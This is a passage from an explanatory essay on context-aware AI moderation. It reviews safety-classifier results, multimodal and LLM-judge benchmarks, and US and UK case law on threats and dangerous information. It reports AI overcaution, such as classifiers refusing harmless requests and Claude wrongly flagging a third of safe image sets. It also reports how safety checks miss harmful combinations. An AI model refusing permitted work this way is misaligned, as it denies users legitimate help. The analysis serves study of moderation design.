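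The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the separate checks and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. The engineers thought this made little difference, because earlier tests had shown that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. But the exchange classifier also used a larger model to read answers than the old output classifier did.

That difference is harder to dismiss and also explains the higher cost. Some of the improvement may come from a more capable classifier rather than from including the prompt. A cleaner experiment would run one classifier on the same answers with and without their prompts.

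Anthropic's later systems add some evidence:

| System | Serious failures | Test queries | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | about 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last three systems all read the whole exchange. Together they had eight failures in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the separate checks, a result this good would occur about one time in 22. This evidence is more persuasive, although Anthropic also changed the rewards, half the questions and the underlying models.

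The final system flagged 0.05% of traffic in a background trial in December 2025. Anthropic compares this with 0.38% for its first published system, but the 0.073% in the table is a fairer comparison because it comes from the separate checks in the same study. The difference is 500 refusals per million queries instead of 730. These figures do not measure how many refusals were mistakes.

### What tests about weapons leave out

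Weapons instructions are dangerous in any setting, so in Anthropic's tests the prompt mainly helped the classifier recognize what an answer contained. In the exchange about Daniel Marsh, the prompt instead changes the meaning of a name that is harmless on its own. A classifier that is good at recognizing dangerous content may also be good at judging how a prompt changes an answer's meaning, but these tests cannot show that.

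Defamation also depends on facts outside the exchange, such as whether the police arrested the teacher. A classifier that blocks every accusation it detects will block accurate news. A threat may depend on who receives it, or on messages sent weeks earlier in the same conversation.

The low refusal rate might not carry over either. Few people have a good reason to ask for detailed help with a chemical weapon, but journalists, lawyers and worried parents ask about named people and crimes every day.

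### Who is asking, and why

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether context changes people's judgments about other kinds of harm. It paired 450 harmful-looking questions with descriptions of the situation, including who is asking and why. Each question had one context meant to make an answer safe and one meant to make it unsafe, and about 21 people judged each combination of question and context. Context had a large effect on their judgments. If it had no effect, a result this strong would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The exception was questions about crimes against children, which *CASE-Bench* labels unsafe in every context.

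In the results on Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, seven models from 2023 and 2024 matched the human majority between 78% (GPT-4o) and 89% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the time. Commercial models differed from people particularly in safe contexts, so adding the context often failed to prevent a false positive.

Context can also make an answer look worse. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), evaluators rated financial and health advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Evaluators who knew the user's circumstances rated the same answers significantly less safe than evaluators who knew nothing about the user did. Advice to put savings into shares may suit a salaried engineer but not someone who needs the money for next month's rent.

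Both studies supplied the context as a fact. A moderator usually has only the user's word for it, so context is likely to help less.

### Harmless pictures with harmless words

Researchers have studied combinations of pictures and text for longer. The Hateful Memes Challenge, which Meta released in 2020, contains 10,000 memes. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) gives the best-known example, in which the compliment "love the way you smell today" becomes an insult when placed on a picture of a skunk. The dataset also includes harmless variants, made by changing only the picture or only the words, to catch classifiers that use just one of the two. It is still in use, for instance in *Learn Before You Judge* (2026).

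Hateful memes are also still difficult to classify. *SingGuard* (2026) compared safety classifiers on several kinds of image, and hateful memes were the hardest for every model. None scored above 0.87 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a classifier misses harmful items or flags harmless ones. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested general models on a different set of memes, 354 in all, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 78.8% of the time, though companies have released stronger models since.

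*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models that understand a picture and text separately also understand them together. According to Apple, where the researchers work, models were over 90% accurate on a picture or text alone but only 20–55% accurate when they had to consider both. In 34% of the errors, the model had classified each part correctly, so seeing both parts is not enough to ensure that a model judges the combination correctly.

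A high score can also be misleading, because many tests put the harm in only the picture or only the text. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts tests by where the harm is. In one called SIUO, the picture and the text are each safe on their own. In others, the text is innocuous but the picture is harmful, so a good image classifier could do well without reading the text.

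*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes a test in which a classifier must consider both the picture and the request to do well. Each group of four cases pairs each of two scenes, one safe and one dangerous, with each of two requests, one to describe something and one to do something. For example, the scenes could be a full and an empty swimming pool, and the requests "What color are the tiles?" and "Encourage my son to dive in". Only encouraging him to dive into the empty pool is dangerous. A rule that considers only the picture or only the request can rank the dangerous case first in at most half of the groups. A probe that used a model's internal information about both ranked it first in 95.8%.

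A company could test an exchange classifier for defamation in the same way, by pairing both "Which teacher did the police arrest?" and "Which teacher won the chess prize?" with each of the answers "Daniel Marsh" and "I don't know". If the classifier flags "Daniel Marsh" as the answer to the chess question, it is reacting to the name, and if it flags "I don't know" as the answer to the arrest question, it is reacting to the question.

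Harmless pictures can also become harmful together. Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, give the example of scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. Commercial moderation services caught only 10–30% of such sets, though the researchers had to paste the pictures into one image for them. The best general models did much better:

| Model | Harmful sets caught | Safe sets correctly allowed |
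|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 67% |
| MiShield-8B, trained for this task | 92% | 90% |

Claude caught more of the harmful sets than any other model, but it also wrongly flagged a third of the safe ones as telling sinister stories. If one set in a thousand were harmful, Claude would flag about 350 safe sets for every harmful one it caught. MiShield's balance between catching harmful sets and passing safe ones is impressive for a small model, but Lv and colleagues trained and tested it on examples from the same collection, so it may do worse on pictures from elsewhere.

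### When context makes a classifier worse

A court would read a meme together with the post it appeared in. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (Xing, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,455 memes, first alone and then with their posts. With the posts, accuracy at recognizing hate fell for five models, rose for two and stayed the same for one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped from 90.3% to 86.5%, while Gemini-3 improved from 67.0% to 73.4%. Qwen's scores are probably too high, because it was one of three models that proposed the labels. Six of the eight models also did worse with the post when they had to identify the kind of hatred. Xing and colleagues suggest that the extra text often introduces ambiguity.

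A classifier can also give one half too much weight. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested requests to edit pictures. Gemini and GPT refused 87.1% and 81.6% of edits with harmful intent, whether the original picture was safe or not. But they blocked less than a quarter of neutral edits to unsafe pictures, which suggests they relied mainly on the wording of the request. They also blocked 14.0% and 11.5% of harmless edits to safe pictures with themes such as violence. Gemini's rate fell to 3.6% when the pictures had neutral themes. Someone who wants to brighten a photograph of a boxing match may therefore get a refusal because of its subject.

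Other classifiers receive context but make little use of it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* tested 13 AI judges. Explanations of recent slang and events raised their average F1 by 0.06, and irrelevant explanations did not noticeably hurt performance. In a multilingual collection, however, the judges kept the same verdict on more than 70% of prompts whatever extra information they received.

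The judges were even less responsive to new rules, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to give them a legal test. When the researchers changed the safety policy so that over 15% of verdicts should have changed, only about 5% did. Removing the policy made almost no difference. But the judges adapted more than twice as well when they had to sort prompts into categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe". Evidently they could follow much of the new policy, but their training had fixed how they applied the label "unsafe".

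In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they gave more than 20 models the rules of different online forums. The models had particular trouble when a forum permitted something their training discouraged, such as a sexual question on a health forum. A company that writes Lord Bridge's rule about headlines into its moderator's instructions should check that the verdicts change, because the moderator may keep applying the standard it learned in training.

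### What image generators check

Image generators have combined several checks for years. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes separate classifiers for prompts and finished images. Neither kind could replace the other, because an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes produced a suggestive picture when the prompt described only someone enjoying a picnic, and a prompt that looked unsafe could produce a safe picture.

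OpenAI learned this partly by mistakenly labeling training images according to whether a classifier had flagged their prompts, which taught the image classifier many wrong answers. Correcting the labels raised the image classifier's score on one test from 73.9 to 81.1, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Whoever labels an exchange likewise has to consider both the prompt and the output, rather than reuse a label already attached to one of them.

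OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a text classifier followed by a monitor that reasons about the company's rules. The monitor checks the text and pictures going into the generator, then the finished image. OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures, and 685 of the 3,112 resulting images broke the rules. The image check alone caught 87.3% of those 685 and the prompt check alone caught 77.2%. Together they caught 96.1%. In "thinking" mode, the generator produced a much smaller share of prohibited images, but the two checks together caught only 87.5% of them.

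Checking the inputs can help in the case of the man who uploads a photograph of his colleague, because the monitor has both her picture and his instruction. But the 96.1% comes from combining separate checks, and the card does not describe the output check as using the prompt. If the instruction and the finished swimsuit picture each seem acceptable on their own, both checks let the picture through.

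The test might not even count that picture as a failure, because the 685 were images a grader had judged to break the rules. OpenAI could count the cases this leaves out by having people grade the same images with and without the prompt.

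## Threats: how setting and history change what words mean

Even a classifier that processes a whole exchange has no information about what happened before it, and a threat often gets its force from that history.

In August 1966, 18-year-old Robert Watts joined a discussion among young people at a rally in Washington. He said he had received his draft classification and would not report for his medical examination. If the Army ever made him carry a rifle, he added, "the first man I want to get in my sights is L.B.J." An Army investigator was listening, and a jury convicted Watts of threatening President Lyndon Johnson.

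In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed Watts's conviction, calling his remark crude political hyperbole. It largely accepted three points that, according to the opinion on FindLaw, his lawyer had made at trial: Watts was speaking in a political debate, his statement depended on an event he had vowed would never happen, and he and the crowd laughed afterwards. Lawyers now call these the Watts factors, according to MTSU.

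None of these facts would have been enough alone. Assassins also have political opinions, and a gunman had killed Johnson's predecessor less than three years earlier. Many real threats are conditional, such as "pay me or I'll burn down your shop". Watts's condition helped him because he had just sworn not to let it happen. The laughter is good evidence of how his listeners understood him, but a moderator with only a transcript of his words would not know about it.

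### Posters that contained no threat

History can also make mild words frightening. In 1995 the American Coalition of Life Activists (ACLA), an anti-abortion group, published a poster headed "GUILTY". It accused thirteen abortion doctors of crimes against humanity, gave their addresses, and offered a reward for information that would lead to them losing their licenses. A second poster was about one doctor, Robert Crist. Neither poster said anyone would hurt the doctors.

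The doctors knew that in 1993 and 1994 gunmen had killed three other doctors, David Gunn, George Patterson and John Britton, after each had appeared on an earlier "Wanted"-style poster. A website connected with ACLA listed abortion providers, with the names of the dead crossed out and the names of the wounded in gray.

In *Planned Parenthood v. American Coalition of Life Activists* (2002), the Ninth Circuit held, six to five, that the posters were true threats. Judge Rymer (2002) wrote that a statement is a threat if a reasonable person would foresee that its recipients, given the entire context, would take it as a serious expression of intent to injure them. A year earlier, a smaller panel of the same court had ruled that the posters were protected speech. The Los Angeles Times' *Abortion Foes Are Ruled a Threat* reported that the full court upheld the injunction against ACLA but told the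 trial judge to reconsider the punitive damages.

All five dissenters joined an opinion by Judge Alex Kozinski. He accepted that the doctors had good reason to be afraid, since "bullets kill their victim regardless of who pulls the trigger" (quoted in the Cult Education Institute's *Abortion Foes Lose on First Amendment*). But he thought a threat must convey that the speaker or the speaker's associates will carry out the violence, and that ACLA's posters did not. He also distinguished a message sent directly to its target from a public protest. In a 1982 case about a boycott of white-owned shops, the Supreme Court had protected a civil rights organizer who told a crowd that boycott-breakers would have their necks broken.

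Kozinski's distinction is important because without it, anyone who predicts violence could be liable for threatening it. A newspaper that warned the thirteen doctors of the danger might have used much the same words as a frightening letter. The distinction is less persuasive for these posters, because ACLA chose a format that had preceded three killings, and a doctor who found his own name in it could feel threatened without knowing who would do the shooting.

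The history behind the posters was at least public, so a moderator could have learned it from the news. If a user asks an AI system for a "Wanted" poster of a retiring colleague, with a reward of one free lunch, the moderator has no reason to object. If the user asks for the same layout with the name and home address of a doctor at an abortion clinic, the doctor will read it with the three murders in mind.

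### Five factors and a six-word message

Crist, the doctor on ACLA's second poster, was also the target in an earlier case. Regina Dinwiddie, who protested outside his clinic in Kansas City, used a bullhorn to tell him to remember Dr. Gunn and to warn him that the same could happen to him. She never said that she would do it herself. In *United States v. Dinwiddie* (1996), the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that these were threats. It listed factors for deciding such cases:

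- how the recipient and other listeners reacted;
- whether the threat was conditional;
- whether the speaker communicated it directly to the victim;
- whether the speaker had said similar things to the victim before;
- whether the victim had reason to think the speaker was inclined to violence.

The court did not treat the list of factors as complete or assign them weights. In Dinwiddie's case, most of them supported finding a threat. She spoke to Crist directly and repeatedly, she was known for arguing that people may kill doctors to prevent abortions, and he wore a bulletproof vest.

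The factors are more revealing when applied to a message that looks kind. A woman gets a text after a party that says "I saw you got home safely". If it comes from the friend who shared her taxi, she takes it as friendly. But it could come from her former husband, who once broke her wrist. She has not told him where she now lives, yet last week he texted her that he liked her new curtains. In that case she reads the same message as a threat and calls the police.

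In both cases the message is unconditional and addressed directly to her, so the two factors visible in the message cannot distinguish the friend from the former husband. The other three (her reaction, the earlier text and the broken wrist) distinguish them easily, and all three lie outside the message.

### The seashells

In May 2025 James Comey, whom President Donald Trump had fired as head of the FBI in 2017, posted an Instagram photograph of seashells arranged to read "86 47". He captioned it "Cool shell formation on my beach walk" (Roberts, 2026, *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case*). In April 2026 a grand jury in North Carolina indicted him for threatening to kill or injure the president and for sending a threat across state lines.

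Trump is the 47th president, so the dispute is about what "86" means. The number began as soda-counter slang in the 1930s for an item that had sold out, and later came to mean refusing to serve a customer or throwing someone out. Merriam-Webster notes that some people have used it to mean "kill", but leaves that sense out of its definition because it is recent and rare.

Prosecutors argue that an objective viewer could read Comey's seashell post as "Kill President Trump". They point to assassination plots and attempts in the months before and after it. *'No serious dispute' that Comey's seashell post could be read as a Trump threat* (Tucker, 2026) reports that they also doubt Comey found the shells by chance, because the shells lay four miles from where he was staying and nobody else seems to have seen them. They suggest that he wanted attention for a novel he was about to publish. When his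 publishing agent told him he had gone viral, Comey replied that he hadn't intended this, "but I'll be OK if it sells books".

Some of this evidence helps Comey. Two minutes before he posted the picture, his wife texted him the harmless definition of "86", "to get rid of or refuse service". Wanting to sell books is also a different motive from wanting to frighten the president. Whether he arranged the shells himself may affect how much a jury trusts him, but it doesn't change the two numbers his followers saw.

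Comey's lawyers describe "86 47" as a common political slogan found on thousands of items for sale online. Even if it could suggest violence, they argue, a reasonable observer would see only hyperbole, and the Supreme Court has protected far more threatening speech, as Richer and Tucker (2026) report in *Comey says seashells post was political speech, not a threat*. Comey deleted the post soon after sharing it and wrote that he hadn't realized "some folks associate those numbers with violence". He then told the local police chief about the controversy and agreed to a Secret Service interview, according to ABC News' *James Comey files motion seeking dismissal of seashell indictment* (2026).

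The *Dinwiddie* factors mostly favor him. He posted the picture to his followers rather than sending it to Trump, and nobody has suggested that Trump had reason to think him violent. Prosecutors can argue that the post was unconditional and alarmed officials. But alarm is weaker evidence when it comes from a speaker's political opponents, who may have their own reasons for finding his words frightening.

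In September 2026 Judge Louise Flanagan moved Comey's arraignment, where he will enter a plea, to January 2027. She had yet to rule on four defense motions, including one to dismiss the indictment arguing that the post was not a true threat, according to Raw Story's *Judge punts James Comey trial to 2027 with 'true threat' challenge* (2026). *Counterman* also requires prosecutors to prove that he was at least reckless.

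### A flag with the same number

Another court has already ruled on "8647". Protesters in Washington who wanted Congress to impeach Trump flew a flag with the number on it. The National Park Service treated the flag as a threat to the president and made them take it down, so they sued. In *Accountability Now USA v. Griess* (2026), Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the protesters.

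He began with the dictionary but went on to the context, because he thought nobody could decide in the abstract whether "8647" is a threat. The flag had stars and no knives, skulls or nooses. It hung from a tent among four signs that read "IMPEACH. CONVICT. REMOVE." When a Secret Service officer asked a volunteer about it, she said she wanted Trump to "live forever and rot in jail". At one point the government's lawyers suggested that even "remove" on the signs might mean "kill".

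The government's better argument was that widespread news of Comey's indictment had changed the number's meaning, because people now knew that "86" could mean killing. Moss found that the articles had reported only what officials alleged. The protesters had also bought their flag six months before the indictment. His answer prevents circular reasoning in which officials call a phrase a threat, newspapers report it, and the reports are then treated as proof that the phrase is threatening. An AI company could make the same mistake if it retrained its classifier on phrases the classifier had flagged.

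Three doctors had died after appearing on posters similar to ACLA's. By contrast, the Secret Service had opened more than 1,300 investigations into "86 47", and the government could not show that any of them had linked the phrase to actual violence. A moderator should have evidence of such a link before it treats a common expression as a coded threat.

Moss's decision does not bind Flanagan, and the facts differ, as Calvert (2026) points out in *Numbers, Seashells, and Social Media*. Comey's photograph had no impeachment signs or violent images around it, so a judge has less context pointing toward or away from a threat. Moss limited his own order to similar displays in a "substantially similar context", so "8647" could still be a threat in a different context, for instance if someone painted it on the door of a Secret Service agent's house beside a drawing of a rifle.

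### An airport joke and a protest slogan

In January 2010 Paul Chambers learned that snow had closed Robin Hood Airport in the north of England, from which he was due to fly. He told his roughly 600 Twitter followers that the airport had "a week and a bit" to sort itself out, or he would be "blowing the airport sky high!!" An airport manager found the tweet days later. Staff did not consider it a credible threat but passed it to the police, who arrested Chambers. Magistrates convicted him of sending a menacing message, and he lost his job.

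The English High Court quashed the conviction in *Chambers v DPP* (2012). It held that a message is not menacing if it does not frighten the people who receive it or might reasonably be expected to see it. Chambers had written to his followers under his own name and had given more notice than a bomber normally would. None of his followers seems to have been alarmed.

Chambers's tweet was conditional, but the condition was a demand, so it looked more like extortion than Watts's remark did. A classifier that treated "if" or "otherwise" as a sign of innocence would judge the tweet correctly, but for a bad reason, and it would also let through many blackmail threats.

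Moderators can misread language as well as humor. In 2022 a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, with his beard drawn as a fist around a chained woman. The text included "marg bar Khamenei", literally "death to Khamenei". Meta removed the post for inciting violence. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, overturned the removal in January 2023. It found that Iranian protesters commonly use the phrase to mean "down with Khamenei", and that the post was political criticism of a government, not a credible threat.

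The board did not approve "marg bar" before every name. It contrasted the slogan with the same words about the novelist Salman Rushdie, whose death an Iranian religious ruling demanded in 1989 and who was stabbed in August 2022. It also noted that "death to" is not ordinary political rhetoric in English, so a classifier that translates the slogan word for word before judging it will miss the political meaning. The Secret Service made a similar mistake with "86" when it chose a rare meaning over the common one.

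A moderator can manage these disputes because the necessary facts are public. It can learn how Iranians use a phrase, and it can usually tell whether a user wants a banner for a demonstration or a note to put in somebody's letterbox.

### Violence described in private

A threat also needs someone to threaten. In late 1994 Abraham Alkhabaz, a University of Michigan student who used the name Jake Baker, exchanged emails with a man he knew as Arthur Gonda about abducting and hurting women. He had also posted a violent sexual story online that used a classmate's real name, but prosecutors eventually based their charges on the emails alone.

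In *United States v. Alkhabaz* (1997), the Sixth Circuit held 2–1 that the emails were not threats. Under the majority's test, a message is a threat only if a reasonable person would take it as a serious expression of intent to injure and as an attempt to achieve something through intimidation. The majority thought Alkhabaz and Gonda were sharing fantasies to become friends, and that neither was trying to frighten the other. The dissenting judge replied that the statute mentions no such purpose. He would have let a jury decide whether Alkhabaz meant what he wrote.

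This objection is partly right, because a man who tells a friend in detail how he will attack his neighbor may be more dangerous than one who shouts at the neighbor over a fence. But the harm in a threat is mainly the fear it causes, and a person who never hears the words isn't afraid of them. The danger that the man will act is a reason to investigate him, but it doesn't make his words a threat.

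The same separation is useful with chatbots. A user who types that he dreams of strangling his landlord has not threatened the landlord. The system may reasonably ask whether he is safe or whether he means it, and the company may want a person to read the conversation. If he then asks the system to turn his dream into a note to push under the landlord's door, the description becomes a threat, even if the wording hardly changes. A moderator needs to read both turns to see this.

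### When the user asks for the message

A man asks an AI system to write a short, friendly text telling Anna that he saw she got home safely. The system produces the message from the party, or something close to it.

A moderator has information on two of the five *Dinwiddie* factors, because the message is unconditional and he plans to send it to Anna directly. It has information about earlier messages only if he mentions them or had the system write them, and none about whether he has ever hit her. Anna has not reacted yet, because he has not sent anything. The courts in *Watts* and *Chambers* could consider how real listeners had behaved, but a moderator of drafts has to predict Anna's reaction using only his description of her.

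*Alkhabaz* suggests also looking at the purpose of a message. People who ask for help with a message usually explain its purpose, because that helps the system write a better one. Suppose he adds: "She moved and blocked my number. I want her to realize I know where she is." His aim is now intimidation, and under Rymer's test any reasonable person would foresee that Anna will take the message as a threat. The system should refuse, however friendly the wording. A request to phrase the text so that "the police can't do anything about it" is almost as clear.

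Most users will not add anything like this. The system could then ask the sender how he knows Anna got home, and include the answer in the message: "Saw your light go on from the taxi. Glad you're back!" A friend loses nothing by explaining this, and the message becomes less menacing because it was menacing partly because Anna had to wonder how he knew. This does not protect her from a man who lies or deletes the first sentence.

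As with Alan Pryce's biography, the user could write the text himself, so moderation matters more when the system contributes something he lacks. That might be the skill to write a text that will frighten only Anna or, if the system works as an agent, the ability to find her new address and send the message for him. An agent with access to his messages may also be able to see how Anna answered the last one. Her answer would supply much of the missing history, and the agent should consider it before sending anything, but a company shouldn't search every user's correspondence just to check a greeting.

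The test is how a reasonable person in Anna's position, knowing what she knows about the user, would read the text. A moderator can only approximate this. It should use what it can learn about Anna from the conversation and otherwise imagine an ordinary acquaintance. As with requests for pictures, it can believe the user when he says something that counts against him, such as that Anna has blocked him, but it should doubt his claim that she will find the text funny.

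Judges who had full evidence still disagreed about the hard cases. The Ninth Circuit split six to five over the posters. Appeals courts split two to one over Alkhabaz's emails and over Watts's remark, which later went to the Supreme Court. The *Dinwiddie* list makes such disagreements easier to locate but does not settle them. Two moderators could agree on all five factors and still reach different verdicts, because the court never said how much each factor counts. They would agree more often about whether a user has stated an intention to frighten somebody.

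If a moderator wrongly allows a message, the recipient may change her locks, move again or suffer the violence it hinted at, and the company will probably never learn that its system wrote the text. Each wrong refusal is much less serious, but such refusals could be very common because people constantly ask after each other's safety, joke about blowing things up and wish politicians gone. A phrase can also bring suspicion on the people who use it. In Indiana, a state investigator visited Lee Lawmaster at home because he had posted "86" on officials' Facebook pages, and told him to "tone down the political rhetoric", according to the lawsuit described in Law & Crime's *Judge hands Comey and others roadmap to attack '8647' cases* (2026).

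Charalambous (2026) reports in *Judge allows group to fly '86 47' flag in DC* that the Secret Service has said it will investigate any use of "86 47" as a potential threat. That may be reasonable for an agency that guards a president and can send someone to ask questions. The first officer who visited the flag asked about it and left after the volunteer explained it. A moderator can likewise treat an ambiguous phrase as a reason to read the rest of the conversation or have the system ask a question. It should refuse only if it finds something more, such as a stated wish to frighten the recipient or a known history of violence connected to the words.

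## Mental state: what the speaker knew or intended

A text telling Anna that somebody saw her get home safely can terrify her even if the sender didn't realize how it would read. Her fear is the same whether or not he meant to frighten her, but most people would blame him much more if he did. American judges therefore decide separately what a message meant and what its sender was thinking. An AI moderator, which sees only what he typed, has to decide whether what he knew or intended should matter at all.

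### Four mental states

Suppose a man sends his neighbor a photograph of a burned-out car. She is due to testify against his brother. American criminal law distinguishes four things he might have been thinking:

| Mental state | Definition | The man with the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | He wants the result | He hopes to scare her out of testifying |
| Knowledge | He is practically certain of the result, whether or not he wants it | He sends it to win a bet, sure that it will terrify her |
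| Recklessness | He is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead | He realizes she may take it as a threat but thinks it is too funny not to share |
| Negligence | He overlooks a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | He sends it to the whole street as a warning about arson and forgets about the trial |

The Supreme Court's two main cases on threats and mental state both concern the boundary between recklessness and negligence. A speaker is reckless rather than negligent if he noticed the risk.

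### *Elonis* and the man who said he was writing rap lyrics

After his wife left him in May 2010, Anthony Elonis began posting violent lyrics on Facebook under the name Tone Dougie. In one post he adapted a comedy sketch about how it is illegal to say you want to kill the president, replacing the president with his wife. He described a good spot from which to fire a mortar at her house and added a diagram. The details of the house were accurate. Other posts described a massacre in a kindergarten and cutting an FBI agent's throat. His wife feared for her life, but he had also posted disclaimers that the lyrics were fictitious and told another user that writing them was therapeutic.

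The federal threats statute doesn't mention the speaker's mental state. At Elonis's trial, the judge told the jury it was enough that a reasonable person would foresee readers taking his posts seriously, and the prosecutor added that "it doesn't matter what he thinks". The jury convicted him on four of five counts, and he was sentenced to three years and eight months.

In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court reversed Elonis's conviction for threats he posted on Facebook. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion. When a criminal statute doesn't specify a mental state, courts normally presume that it requires a guilty mind about whatever makes the conduct wrong. Posting on Facebook isn't wrong in itself, so the requirement had to apply to the threatening nature of the posts. A reasonable-person test would have let the jury convict Elonis for negligence, which is a common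 basis for civil damages but one on which judges have long been reluctant to send people to prison.

The government replied that its test did consider the defendant's mental state, because he had to know the words and their context. For example, a foreigner who repeated an English threat without understanding it would not be convicted. Roberts answered that courts often judge negligence this way, by asking what a reasonable person who knew what the defendant knew would have realized.

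The Court held that purpose or knowledge would be enough for a conviction, but left recklessness open because neither side had properly argued the point. Justice Thomas, dissenting, complained that this left everyone from appeal judges to Facebook users uncertain. He would have required only that Elonis knew his words and their ordinary meaning in context. He compared the case to obscenity, where a person who mails a book must know what is in it but needn't know that a court will find it obscene. Roberts thought those cases also required the sender to know the "character" of the material. The difference between character and contents is easier to see in a photograph of a burned-out car than in a diagram for a mortar attack.

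### *Counterman* and the fear of being misunderstood

*Elonis* interpreted a single statute. Eight years later, in *Counterman*, the Court decided what the First Amendment requires in every threat prosecution.

Over two years, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a musician. She never replied, and when she blocked him, he opened new accounts. Some messages were greetings, while others told her to die. One read "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you." Chief Justice Roberts later read that message aloud at the Supreme Court hearing and joked that he couldn't promise he had never said it himself. Whalen stopped walking alone and canceled some of her performances. A Colorado jury convicted Counterman under a stalking law that didn't require proof that he understood how his messages would affect her.

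Justice Kagan kept the objective test of what a message means but also required proof of a mental state, because a purely objective rule would silence people who are not threatening anyone, as SCOTUSblog explains. Requiring recklessness gives those people some protection. It also makes some real threats harder to prosecute, as the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* notes, and Kagan accepted that tradeoff.

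For a threat, recklessness means that the speaker knows others could take his words as threatening violence but delivers them anyway. Kagan could have required knowledge or purpose, which would have protected more speech but left more victims without help. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that recklessness was enough for Counterman, who had contacted Whalen repeatedly. She thought the standard was too low for threats in general because it could criminalize a tasteless joke told while drunk.

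Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented, joined by Thomas. She thought an objective test already protected innocent speakers, because it covers only serious expressions of an intent to commit violence and assumes a listener who knows the whole context. She also warned that a mental-state requirement would help deluded speakers who may not realize they are frightening anyone, cunning speakers who can deny knowing it, and lucky speakers who leave no evidence of what they were thinking.

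For a moderator, Barrett has the better argument. A user who is refused loses one answer rather than years of freedom, so fear of being misunderstood should silence fewer people. Cunning users are also a bigger problem for a moderator than for a court, because nobody cross-examines them. A moderator can therefore withhold a message that its recipient would reasonably take as a threat, without deciding what the user intended.

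A company should require more evidence before taking harsher action against a user. If it readily suspends accounts or calls the police, some people will stop asking about violence, including people who are suffering it. Recklessness would be a sensible minimum for a suspension. A report to the police should require something close to a stated purpose, unless somebody seems to be in immediate danger.

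### A manual for contract killers

Unlike a threat, which harms the person who reads it, information usually does harm only when somebody uses it. In 1993 James Perry murdered three people for money, including a disabled child. He had prepared using *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual published by Paladin. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, Paladin conceded, for the purposes of its motion to end the case, that it had intended to attract and assist criminals who wanted instructions. It argued that the First Amendment protected it anyway. The trial judge agreed, but the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit did not (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013).

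Judge Luttig distinguished between arguing that people should break the law, which the First Amendment protects, and teaching them how to do it. He thought *Hit Man* was so detailed that the instructor might as well have been standing beside the murderer. But he accepted that a publisher might not be liable merely because it could foresee, or even knew, that someone would misuse its information.

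Broadcasters feared lawsuits whenever a viewer copied a crime from a film. Luttig answered that a filmmaker presumably never intends to help anyone commit a violent crime, so a copycat misuses the film, while Perry had used *Hit Man* exactly as Paladin intended. This answer relies heavily on Paladin's concession, and no jury decided whether the relatives could have proved Paladin's intent without it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the publisher's insurer decided a jury trial was too risky, according to IBPA's *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case*. Paladin then withdrew the book.

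AI companies are unlikely to make the same concession, and they usually train their systems to refuse such requests. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), the legal scholar and computer scientist Peter Henderson argues that it will be hard to prove that a model's creator knew a terrorist group was using the model for a particular harmful purpose. The creator can also say that the group got around its safeguards.

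In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that it is a mistake to look for intentions in AI programs, which act for people and create risks but lack human-like intentions. If liability required an intention, people could escape it by having a program do the work. Ayres and Balkin would apply objective standards, such as reasonable care, to the people and companies that design, deploy and use these programs. The judge in *Walters* likewise looked for fault in OpenAI's conduct rather than ChatGPT's.

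Ayres and Balkin add that mental-state rules in defamation law exist to stop people from being frightened into silence, and that a program can't be frightened in that way. That is true, but liability can still frighten the company behind the program. Henderson and his co-authors think the First Amendment probably protects much of what chatbots write, partly because users have a right to receive it. A company that had to pay for every careless answer would refuse more questions, including a journalist's question about a real embezzlement. Ayres and Balkin's approach would therefore still discourage lawful speech, even though it doesn't depend on the program's state of mind.

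### First the information, then the excuse

In Britain, simply having certain information can be a crime. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* covers anyone who collects or possesses a record likely to be useful to a terrorist and, since 2019, anyone who views one online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. A person with a "reasonable excuse" has a defense.

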